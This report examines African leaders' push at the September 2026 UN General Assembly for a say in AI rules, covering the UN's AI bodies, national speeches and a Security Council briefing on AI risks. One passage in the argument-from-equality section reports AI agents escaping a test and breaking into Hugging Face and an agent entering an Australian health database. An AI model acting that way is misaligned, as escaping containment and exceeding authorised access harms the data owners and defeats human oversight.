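# African leaders' push at the September 2026 UN General Assembly for a say in AI rules

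## The UN's role in AI and Africa's place in it before September 2026

In September 2026, African presidents and ministers went to New York for the annual opening of the United Nations General Assembly, and some of them spent part of their time there on artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to help write the rules for AI, share in its benefits, and have the means to build and use it at home.

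African leaders were asking from a weak position. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. American and Chinese companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable of those models. At the UN, though, an African state has the same vote as the United States, which partly explains why African leaders took the matter there.

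### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council (Article 10). It can also set up subsidiary bodies (Article 22), and it controls the UN's budget (Article 17). On AI, it can therefore recommend a course of action, or create and fund a forum or an expert group.

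UN General Assembly resolutions have no legal force except on the UN's own budget, as a guide by the children's rights organisation CRIN explains, and the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect adds that the Assembly cannot enforce its recommendations. The Assembly addresses these to states and to the Security Council, so an AI developer has to obey one only if a government writes it into national law. Governments that want binding international rules need a treaty, which any government can decline to join.

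Resolutions can still matter. The 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which now frame most of the UN's development work, come from a 2015 Assembly resolution. But resolutions depend on governments choosing to act on them.

The speeches that make the news each September are part of the general debate, in which governments take turns setting out their positions, with little debate between them. No one proposes a text for adoption, and there is no vote. In 2025, 189 of the 193 member states spoke over six days, by the United Nations' count.

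Negotiation follows the general debate and happens mostly in private. The Assembly divides most of its agenda among six Main Committees, diplomats negotiate drafts in informal consultations, and the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. A president who asks for help with AI in a speech only puts the request on the record. To take it further, the president's diplomats have to get it into a draft and keep it there while other states, some of them hostile to it, try to remove it. Leaders also do a good deal of business in private during the week of the debate, in what allAfrica's *The World Comes to New York* (2026) describes as hundreds of bilateral and multilateral meetings.

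The 81st session opened on 8 September 2026 and closes on 7 September 2027. Its theme is "Restoring Trust, Managing Transformation: A United Nations That Delivers for All", according to the United Nations' *81st session* page. Members elected Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh as president on 2 June 2026, when it was the Asia-Pacific states' turn in the regional rotation (United Nations, *President of the 81st Session*). Rahman listed emerging technologies, including AI, as one of six priorities, China Daily reported.

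The United Nations scheduled the general debate for 22 to 26 September and 28 September. Its *General Assembly High-level Week 2026* (2026) page describes accompanying special meetings on climate, sea-level rise, pandemics, racism and the right to development. None was dedicated to AI, but the Kigali newspaper The New Times, in allAfrica's *What to Know Ahead of UN General Assembly* (2026), expected AI governance to come up in other discussions alongside them.

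### From the Global Digital Compact to two AI bodies

The UN's AI bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. World leaders adopted it by consensus on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future (United Nations, 2024). They committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on how to govern it. They postponed decisions on how many experts the panel would have, who would choose them, and what the dialogue would produce.

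Governments settled those details over the following year in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The four-page resolution, whose title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), defines what both bodies may do. Neither may address military AI, so governments have to raise concerns about autonomous weapons elsewhere.

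The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs where they see a need, drawing on existing research into what AI can do and what harm it may cause. These reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can tell governments what the evidence on job losses shows, but not what to do about it. The Assembly's membership rules require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, exclude UN employees, and allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

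The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The agenda includes safety, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. It also covers "capacity gaps", the UN's term for many countries' lack of the computing power and skills to do much with AI. At the end, the two co-chairs write a non-binding summary, which member states don't vote on.

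The second Dialogue will be closer to a negotiation. It is due to take place in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations page on the Dialogue. Its co-chairs have to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will go into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.

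The Dialogue's future is less secure than the Panel's. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants in a July 2026 discussion noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the Panel has a three-year remit. African leaders' September speeches came eight months before the only scheduled talks at which governments are supposed to agree on anything about AI in this forum, and about a year before the session in which the Assembly reviews it.

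### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions.

An appointment like this normally goes through without a vote. The United States asked for one, and it and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the two AI bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate objected to the Russian expert on the list. Tunisia was the only African country to abstain.

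Eight of the Panel's 40 members come from African states, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is 20% of the Panel, slightly below African states' 28% share of UN membership but far above Africa's share in any count of AI supercomputers. Both co-chairs are from outside Africa: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

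Several of these people work outside their home countries. Four of the eight hold university posts in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zürich and Rita Orji at Dalhousie in Canada. Vukosi Marivate is at the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende is at Makerere University in Uganda, while Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. He told AI4D, a research network on AI for development, that he would press for assessments centred on how people in developing countries live.

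None of the eight speaks for a government, which seems easy to forget when officials count African seats. A Panel member can influence which questions the Panel studies and how it weighs the evidence.

The preliminary report, which the Panel released on 1 July 2026, suggests that the Panel considered questions from poorer countries. One of its main findings is that the AI divide concerns the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as access to it. The Panel found that giving a country AI tools does not bring it equal benefit unless it also has the data, skills and institutions to use them. It also described a dilemma for every government: by the time good evidence about a risk exists, it may be too late to act on it. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to add policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. A first comprehensive report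 is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Guterres told the opening session that it gave every country "a seat at the table", in the words of *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. All 193 member states could attend, and delegations from 163 countries did, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts of the countries differ slightly.

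In Geneva, Senegal's minister for communications and digital affairs co-chaired the session on AI divides. According to the United Nations transcript, the minister argued that every country should be able to build its own capability and fit AI to its national priorities. Gabon's digital economy minister co-chaired the session on opportunities and said, according to that session's transcript, that poorer economies cannot even aspire to do AI the way the big economies do, so somebody has to develop a different kind of AI that suits them.

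In the preparations before September, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The governments came from every region, so the result doesn't isolate an African view. But it does mean that African governments asking for computing power and training had priorities similar to those of governments as a group, and different from those of the companies, academics and campaigners who took part.

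The Geneva meeting's conclusions were mild. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs observed "emerging convergence". The first is that AI could help development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills decide who benefits, and closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations probably objected to much of this, and no government took on an obligation by attending.

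A few African leaders had meanwhile found another way to take part in discussions about AI. On 2 July President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the heads of ITU and the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission has no power over anyone either, but it puts some African presidents in direct contact with the people who sell the chips and cloud services.

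### How African states act at the UN

An African government can present its position at the UN in several ways, and may use all of them in the same week. It speaks for itself in the general debate, but in negotiations it often works through the African Group, one of five regional groups that states use for elections and consultation.

African countries have influence when they act together, and this helped secure the Global Digital Compact. On the day the Compact was adopted, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, complaining that the negotiations lacked transparency, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The outcome was uncertain enough that Guterres had three speeches ready. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 UN members, responded with a motion not to vote on the amendment, and 143 countries backed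 it, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The General Assembly then adopted the Pact, with the Compact attached.

Most African states also belong to the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. One member speaks for the whole bloc. At the February 2026 vote, Uruguay's delegate did so and called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. Other members usually endorse the bloc's statement and then add their own points. In a discussion with the Panel's co-chairs, the UAE Mission to the UN aligned itself with the Group of 77 and the League of Arab States, then raised questions about energy and disability. Egypt, Tunisia and the other North African states can do the same, and can also align themselves with the African Group.

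Bloc positions don't bind their members. Speaking for the group, Uruguay's delegate regretted that a vote on the Panel had taken place, but Tunisia, a member, abstained.

Common African positions come mainly from the African Union (AU). The AU has 55 member states, one more than the African Group at the UN, because it includes the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara, which is not a UN member. Its main text on AI is the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council of ministers endorsed in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's stated aims are to use AI for African development, build skills, data and computing infrastructure, limit the risks, attract investment and strengthen cooperation within and beyond Africa. It runs to 2030, and each government decides how much of it to carry out.

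## Which African leaders spoke and what they said about AI

At least three African governments spoke about AI in the general debate: the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), South Africa and Nigeria. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a roundup for the news site Tech Policy Press, quotes all three.

| Country | Speaker | Rank | Date | Position on AI |
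|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Judith Suminwa Tuluka | Prime minister | 23 September | Keep the UN's Global Dialogue going and create a fund for AI capacity |
| South Africa | Ronald Lamola | Foreign minister | 24 September | Give Africa a stake in shaping the rules |
| Nigeria | Kashim Shettima, for President Bola Tinubu | Vice-president | 24 September | Don't let fear of AI decide the country's technological future |

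The full number is probably higher. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said in closing the debate that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke had addressed AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix cover only 11 governments, so their roundup leaves out most of those 128 speeches. Rahman's total also does not show how many of the 128 were African. Since 66 delegations did not raise AI and Africa has only 54 UN members, the African share could in principle be very high or very low.

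### What the DRC asked for

"The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," Suminwa told the Assembly. Suminwa was warning that AI could add a similar gap to the existing one between people who have internet access and devices and people who don't. This worry is common among poorer countries. Bangladesh's prime minister made almost the same remark a day later and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

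Suminwa backed the UN's Global Dialogue and a proposed UN fund to help countries build AI capacity, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Supporting the Dialogue requires very little of a government, but the support could matter at the Assembly's review in its next session. The fund is harder to get because somebody has to pay for it.

Suminwa also connected AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. The DRC mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in many rechargeable batteries. Lamola made a similar connection between AI and Africa's minerals, so two of the three governments in the table presented their countries as suppliers to the AI industry as well as customers. The DRC probably has less bargaining power with AI companies than its share of the cobalt market suggests, because many of the batteries that data centres use for backup power contain no cobalt.

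The DRC's speech also had less room for AI because it addressed the war in the east of the country. Rwanda and the DRC gave the Assembly opposing accounts of the fighting there, in which the Rwanda-backed M23 rebels have seized the cities of Goma and Bukavu, according to UN News' *Africa* (2026), a recap of the debate's second day.

African governments had made similar requests a year earlier, in the 2025 general debate. According to dig.watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, Malawi called for a global framework to make AI ethical, inclusive and accessible to every country, and warned that AI without clear governance could deepen inequality and undermine security, while Egypt wanted more effort to give developing countries access to AI. According to dig.watch's summary of another day's speeches, the Republic of Congo asked for investment in AI to help developing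 countries, and Nigeria said that AI must stand for "Africa included". The site produces these summaries partly with AI, so they are more reliable for the subjects governments raised than for their exact words.

The African governments that raised AI in 2026 were among about two-thirds of speakers who did so. Four years earlier, by Rahman's count, only five delegations in the Assembly had raised it. The wider attention made the subject harder to dismiss, but also made it harder for any one speech to stand out.

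### Who the "African leaders" were

In news headlines, "African leaders" can mean anyone from a president to a minister. Of the three speakers in the table, only Suminwa heads a government, and her country, the DRC, also has a president. Vice-President Shettima read out President Tinubu's statement, so Nigeria's position carried the president's authority.

Lamola spoke for South Africa as its foreign minister. President Cyril Ramaphosa also appealed to the Assembly that week, but for an International Panel on Inequality, according to allAfrica's *What African Leaders Are Focusing on at UN General Assembly #UNGA* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*, reported that by 22 September South Africa was asking for a statement from the Assembly that would commit governments to developing a global AI governance framework.

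A government's choice of speaker is weak evidence of its interest in AI, because each delegation gives one speech covering all its concerns. A deputy who speaks in a president's place delivers the passage on AI along with those on war and debt. Of the 194 speakers worldwide, 113 were heads of state or government, 11 were vice-presidents and 48 were ministers, according to figures from Rahman in allAfrica (2026).

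Leaders also discussed AI outside their speeches. Ghana's president, John Mahama, discussed trade, AI and economic turnaround with world leaders during the week, according to the headline of a release from The Presidency, Republic of Ghana (2026). The headline does not include Ghana's position on AI.

Coverage of Mahama's speech to the Assembly on 24 September concentrated on subjects other than AI. That morning, Graphic Online's *President Mahama addresses UN today* (2026) predicted that reparatory justice (redress for historical wrongs such as slavery) would dominate. According to the text in Graphic Online's *What President Mahama said at 81st Session of UNGA [FULL STATEMENT]* (2026), Mahama began with his family and the languages he speaks, then moved to the equality of all people and nations. He told the Assembly that Africa wanted an equal partnership based on mutual respect and was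 not asking for aid, according to a Turkish news report, Son Dakika's *Gana Cumhurbaşkanı Mahama BM kürsüsünde isyan etti* (2026). He also asked how many more civilians had to die in Gaza before the international community used its moral authority.

Mahama's point about partnership is a general argument about Africa's place in the world, and it would be a stretch to count it as a request about AI. It still fits the demand for a say in AI rules quite well, because a government that wants to be an equal partner is unlikely to be satisfied with free access to someone else's AI system.

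The Kenyan newspaper The Standard presented the week as a joint African effort. On 24 September it published Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* and ran the same article under a second headline, *African leaders take digital state agenda to UNGA Summit*. The summary under both headlines describes African leaders as increasingly taking the continent's "digital transformation agenda" to the UN. The summary names no leaders and doesn't mention AI.

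The two headlines describe rather different campaigns. Digital transformation usually includes digital identity, online payments and online government services. A president could spend a week in New York looking for partners to build these systems without asking for a say in AI rules. The DRC, South Africa and Nigeria did each address AI directly, but their positions differ enough that "push" makes them sound more coordinated than they were.

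### AI beside debt, climate, conflict and Security Council reform

By Rahman's count, more delegations worldwide spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, although AI had hardly come up four years earlier. The count doesn't measure how long each delegation spoke about AI or how much it cared about the subject. Rahman said that peace came before everything else in the speeches.

The African coverage suggests a different order of priorities. On the morning of 24 September, allAfrica collected eight stories under the heading of what African leaders were focusing on at the Assembly:

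- Three concerned Africa's lack of a permanent seat on the Security Council or reform of the UN more broadly.
- Two concerned South Africa's proposed inequality panel.
- One concerned debt and development finance, which President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe had raised.
- One concerned the right to development, ahead of the 40th anniversary of the UN's declaration on it.
- One was an overview by the UN Development Programme, which listed AI among the crises facing the world, with conflict, debt, climate shocks and a slowing global economy.

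None of the eight headlines mentions AI or climate change. The list is limited as evidence because allAfrica published it before Lamola and Shettima spoke that day. Editors also choose stories for their readers, and a president criticising the Security Council is easier to report than a paragraph about computing power.

Suminwa had already spoken by then, however, and the daily recap from UN News treated her speech in much the same way, covering the DRC's conflict with Rwanda but not her remarks on AI. The only leader it quoted or paraphrased on AI was Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who wanted strict regulation. African leaders appeared mainly in a passage on the Security Council, where President William Ruto of Kenya complained that 54 African countries have no permanent seat, and King Mswati III of Eswatini called for fair representation and more support for African-led peace efforts.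 The head of Libya's Presidential Council, Mohamed Al-Menfi, spoke about his country's unity and sovereignty.

AI was probably a real but secondary concern for African governments that week. They have dealt with conflict, debt and the Security Council for decades, and have agreed on common demands on some of these, most obviously permanent seats on the Council. They agreed that Africa should not be left behind on AI, but South Africa and Nigeria stressed quite different things.

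Security Council reform and AI are overlapping issues. On 23 September, the day Ruto and Suminwa spoke, the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France called the meeting and argued that AI can spread expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for international security. African states sit on the Council for two-year terms, but none has a permanent seat or a veto. If the Council keeps taking up AI, African states' longstanding complaint about its membership will apply to AI as well.

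## The case for an African seat where AI rules are made

President William Ruto of Kenya gave one of the week's fullest arguments that power at the UN is unequal, but he was talking about the Security Council and international finance, and apparently didn't mention AI. Other African leaders applied similar reasoning to AI, but only in a sentence or two. The full case for an African seat where governments make AI rules therefore has to be pieced together from several speeches.

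### Ruto's speech of 23 September

Ruto said that every country has one vote in the General Assembly, but five hold a permanent power over war and peace that the other 188 lack. Those five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a Security Council resolution. African countries make up more than a quarter of the Assembly's members, but allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026) quotes Ruto as saying that Africa is "permanently discussed, yet permanently excluded" on the Council. Negotiations on reforming the Council began 17 years ago.

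Ruto also argued that the present system of collective security is failing. He counted 65 armed conflicts involving states last year, 13 of them full-scale wars, and nearly a quarter of a million deaths from organised violence. Conflicts between states rose from two to eight in two years, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Warns UN Double Standards Are Eroding Trust in Global Order* (2026).

His other figures were about debt and borrowing. Global public debt reached $102 trillion in 2024. Developing countries owed less than a third of it but paid about $1 trillion in interest, and 46 of them spend more on interest than on health or education. They borrow at two to four times the rates that rich countries pay. Ruto cited a UN Development Programme estimate that subjective judgements in credit ratings have cost African countries about $75 billion.

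The borrowing figures matter for AI, even if Ruto didn't draw the connection, because data centres need a lot of capital up front. A rich country that borrowed $100 million at 4% to build one would owe $4 million a year in interest. At the multiples Ruto described, a developing country would owe $8 million to $16 million a year on the same amount.

Kenya supports the common African position on the UN Security Council, which asks for more elected seats and at least two permanent seats with a veto for as long as any other member has one. The Nairobi outlet Capital FM, in a report carried by allAfrica, put the number of additional elected seats at five, but Ruto (2025) asked for two in *Statement by His Excellency William S. Ruto*. Africa already has three elected seats, so the position probably means five in total.

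Neither of the two detailed news reports of Ruto's 2026 speech says he mentioned AI, though he may have done so briefly. allAfrica had expected him to promote Kenya's interests in AI, energy, health and manufacturing during the trip (*Ruto Takes Kenya's Agenda to Unga 81*, 2026). In his 2025 speech he mentioned AI once, at the end of a list of sectors in which Kenya was adapting to climate change. (The quotations in Versi's *Kenya’s Ruto punches from the shoulder as UNGA winds down* (2026) come from that 2025 speech, although the article presents them as this year's.) Ruto's argument about equality can be extended to AI, but it would be wrong to count him among the leaders who asked the Assembly for a say in AI rules.

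### What African leaders and AU officials said about AI elsewhere

The day before Ruto's speech, President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah of Namibia co-chaired a side event on how far governments had carried out the Pact for the Future, the 2024 declaration that includes the Global Digital Compact. "As Africa, we are not asking for free money," she said, according to allAfrica's *Africa Demands Action* (2026). "Africa, we want fairness."

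Most of the event was about finance. President Bassirou Diomaye Faye of Senegal wanted a fairer financial system and more African influence in the institutions that make global decisions. Ruto, speaking for the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, proposed that the AU and the UN Economic Commission for Africa write a single report on what the Pact had achieved on the continent, in time for the Pact's 2028 review. The commission's head, Claver Gatete, suggested a yearly dashboard and said that success should not be measured by the number of meetings.

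Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, listed AI among the areas of progress and said the Compact was creating a framework for international cooperation on it. South Africa's representatives wanted young Africans at the centre of AI research and innovation. Their request was about who builds AI, and a government could grant it without giving Africa any part in making the rules.

African Union (AU) officials said very little about AI. Selma Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, which runs the organisation day to day, told the same event that there had been some movement on "digital governance" since 2024, but that governments had not yet acted on the full range of their commitments. Two days earlier, the AU had announced three messages for the week: Africa needs a stronger voice in global decisions, it is taking more responsibility for its own future, and it is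 an indispensable partner on global problems. The AU wanted that stronger voice in the Security Council and the international financial institutions. Technology appeared only in a list of subjects for partnership, after trade, and AI did not appear.

President Joseph Boakai of Liberia was more direct, telling the Assembly on 24 September that developing countries must not become "mere consumers of algorithms designed elsewhere", according to the text in the Embassy of Liberia in the United States' *His Excellency Joseph Nyuma Boakai, Sr. Addresses the 81st Session*. He welcomed the UN's Scientific Panel and asked for help in building "true digital sovereignty", meaning roughly a country's control over its own data and systems. He also backed binding ethical norms and more regulation of AI, particularly in war. The UN's new AI bodies cannot take up his request on war, since neither may discuss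 military AI. The DRC, South Africa and Nigeria are also among the African governments known to have raised AI in the debate.

Earlier in the same speech, Boakai asked for a fairer "voice and vote" for developing countries at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, arguing that so few should not govern a system that decides the fate of billions. That argument extends easily to AI.

### The argument from equality

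Taken together, these speeches suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects people everywhere, including in countries that build none of it.
2. People should have a part in making the rules for things that seriously affect them.
3. The bodies that make the rules for AI leave Africa out or keep it at the margin.
4. So the make-up of those bodies must change.

Events in 2026 support the claim that AI affects people everywhere. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation noted. The same could happen to a government database in Ghana.

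A sceptic could answer that being affected by a decision does not always entitle a country to a vote on it. American interest rates affect what Kenya pays on its debts, for example, but Kenya has no vote at the US central bank. African governments also don't need an international seat to regulate AI within their own borders. They can already decide whether a hospital may use a diagnostic tool or the police may use facial recognition.

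I think the sceptic is right about a good many AI rules.

The objection is much weaker for dangers that no national law can keep out. Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks from the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If he is right, even a government with excellent laws depends on the rules other governments set for companies abroad.

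One objection to letting affected people help make the rules is that influence should follow expertise, since a badly informed rule can do harm and few African governments employ people who can assess an advanced model. But few governments anywhere do, so a strict test of expertise would exclude much of Europe as well. Experts can also estimate how likely an accident is, but their expertise doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit, or who should bear it. Those questions concern people's interests, and the people affected have as good a claim to answer them as a computer scientist does.

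Another objection is that influence should follow responsibility. The United States and China host the leading developers, so their governments can enforce a rule and would carry most of the blame for a disaster. That is a good reason to include both countries in making the rules, since a rule that neither accepts won't bind those developers, but it isn't a reason to exclude others. A factory owner is responsible for what goes into the river, but we don't usually conclude that the people downstream should have no say. Bengio gave a further reason not to leave the rules to those who create the risk. The companies say they would slow down if competition allowed it, but he told the Security Council that the race was a product of their own choices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

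Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that a seat belongs to a government, which may not speak for its people. Some African governments hold no competitive elections. Giving each state an equal vote also represents people unequally. Seychelles, with a little over 100,000 people, has the same vote in the Assembly as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Defenders of an African seat can reply that other governments that already hold seats, including China's and Russia's, may not speak for their people either. They can also point out that Africa's 1.5 billion people are a little under a fifth of humanity, which is less than the continent's share of UN membership, but that it has no permanent seat on the Security Council. Ruto himself conceded part of the objection when he said that reform abroad "cannot substitute for accountability at home", although he was talking about debt and corruption.

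Whether Africa is marginal in AI rule-making depends on which bodies make the rules. It is well represented in the Assembly, on the Scientific Panel and at the Global Dialogue, and it has three of the Security Council's 15 seats, roughly in line with its share of the world's population. One could fairly say that Africa already takes part, but the counterargument is that most of its seats are in the bodies with the least power. The United States and China made their own narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and no African government had a vote on it.

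This reply creates a problem for the conclusion. If Washington, Beijing and a few companies make the decisions that count, changing the make-up of a UN body won't by itself move any of those decisions to Africa. The conclusion follows only if the bodies in question have power over AI or will acquire it. Affected countries could also be given a say in other ways, such as by moving decisions to bodies where they already sit.

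A permanent African seat with a veto would make the Security Council fairer, but it would also make a binding rule on AI harder to pass, because one more country could block it. Liberia's foreign minister, Sara Beysolow Nyanti, called a permanent African seat a matter of equity and also wanted governments to reconsider the veto, according to The News' *Liberia Pushes For Africa’s Voice At UNSC*. Abolishing the veto would satisfy the argument from equality as well as extending it to an African country would, and would make it easier for the Council to act. But any of the five countries that hold the veto could block the change by refusing to ratify an amendment to the UN Charter.

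### What "a say" can mean

African leaders used words such as "voice", "stake" and "influence" for several different powers. A government can have one of them without the rest.

| Form of say | What a government can do with it | What African states have now |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | State its view before others decide | A speaking slot in the Assembly and at the Global Dialogue |
| Setting the agenda | Choose what a meeting is about | The right to propose items in the Assembly, and a month as Council president when a member's turn comes |
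| Drafting | Write the text that others then amend | A part in Assembly negotiations, but little of the drafting on the Council |
| Voting | Help to pass or defeat a text | 54 of 193 votes in the Assembly and 3 of 15 on the Council |
| Blocking | Stop a decision that others want | No veto on the Council |
| Inspecting | Check what an AI system can do and whether its developer keeps the rules | No international inspection of AI systems in which to take part |

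By supporting the Global Dialogue, the DRC asked to be heard. South Africa wanted more. It asked for a stake in shaping the rules, which means helping to draft them, and it also tried to set the agenda by requesting an Assembly statement that commits governments to a global framework. Nigeria's warning against fear was about what the rules should contain, rather than how much say African countries should have in them.

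The binding norms Boakai wants would need a treaty or a Security Council decision. Liberia could help draft a treaty and then decline to join if it disliked the result. On the Council it could vote, but only while its term lasts. Of the African requests, only the common African position asks for the power to block decisions. That power would apply to the Council's work as a whole, and would cover AI only if the Council takes it up.

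Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what the most advanced AI can do, Xinhua reported. None of these African leaders is on record as asking to inspect AI systems, but their governments have good reason to be interested. A country that can vote on a safety rule but can't check compliance has to trust the developer or the developer's government. Inspection would need specialists whom most African states don't yet have, though several could share a team.

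### The Security Council meeting on AI

The Council's meeting of 23 September is a useful test because the Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state on peace and security. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting because France held the presidency that month.

Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. None of the four is African, and three run AI companies. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) led with the executives. AI companies had a better chance of being heard on this occasion than most African governments did.

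Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. The last is closest to what African leaders were complaining about. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. African states would probably gain from all of this if the channels and standards were open to them, and a small country may benefit more from joining a warning system than from giving another speech.

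The DRC, Liberia and Somalia were the Council's three African members. Liberia had coordinated this group, known as the A3, and the wider group of ten elected members since 1 August, according to *Liberia Positions Itself at United Nations (UN) Security Council* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Liberia). The three could speak for African priorities, but the press paid them little attention. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, covered the statements of the five permanent members (France, China, Britain, the United States and Russia) and named no African speaker.

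Those five disagreed about who should make the rules. Barrot urged countries to write them together within the UN. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause.

Other African governments had less opportunity to speak than a year earlier. In September 2025 the Council held an open debate on AI, where states outside the Council can ask to speak, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The 2026 meeting was a briefing, where normally only Council members and invited guests speak. So 51 of Africa's 54 UN members would ordinarily have had to rely on the other three to speak for them.

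A briefing gives Security Council members nothing to vote on, but the Council can go much further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It could in principle do something similar for AI that helps people build biological weapons.

Such a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Even if all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, which gives elected members some weight. allAfrica's *Today Boakai Addresses the World. What Will He Say?* (2026) described Liberia as a country whose vote others were seeking on hard security questions. But the three African members cannot defeat a resolution unless at least four others also withhold their support, while the United States can veto it alone.

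They have more power over presidential statements, which are weaker texts that the Council adopts only when all 15 members agree, so any African member can hold one up. On 11 September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first such statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over issues including the wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A similar statement on AI is probably the A3's best chance to get a sentence of their own into a Council text.

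They would do better still if they helped write the first draft. One Council member, or sometimes two, usually "holds the pen" on a subject, which means drafting its resolutions, and the permanent members do this for most subjects. In August, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, spoke for all ten elected members and asked that they share the pen and join the drafting from the start. He wasn't talking about AI in particular, but this may be the most practical of the African requests for AI, since it requires no change to the Charter.

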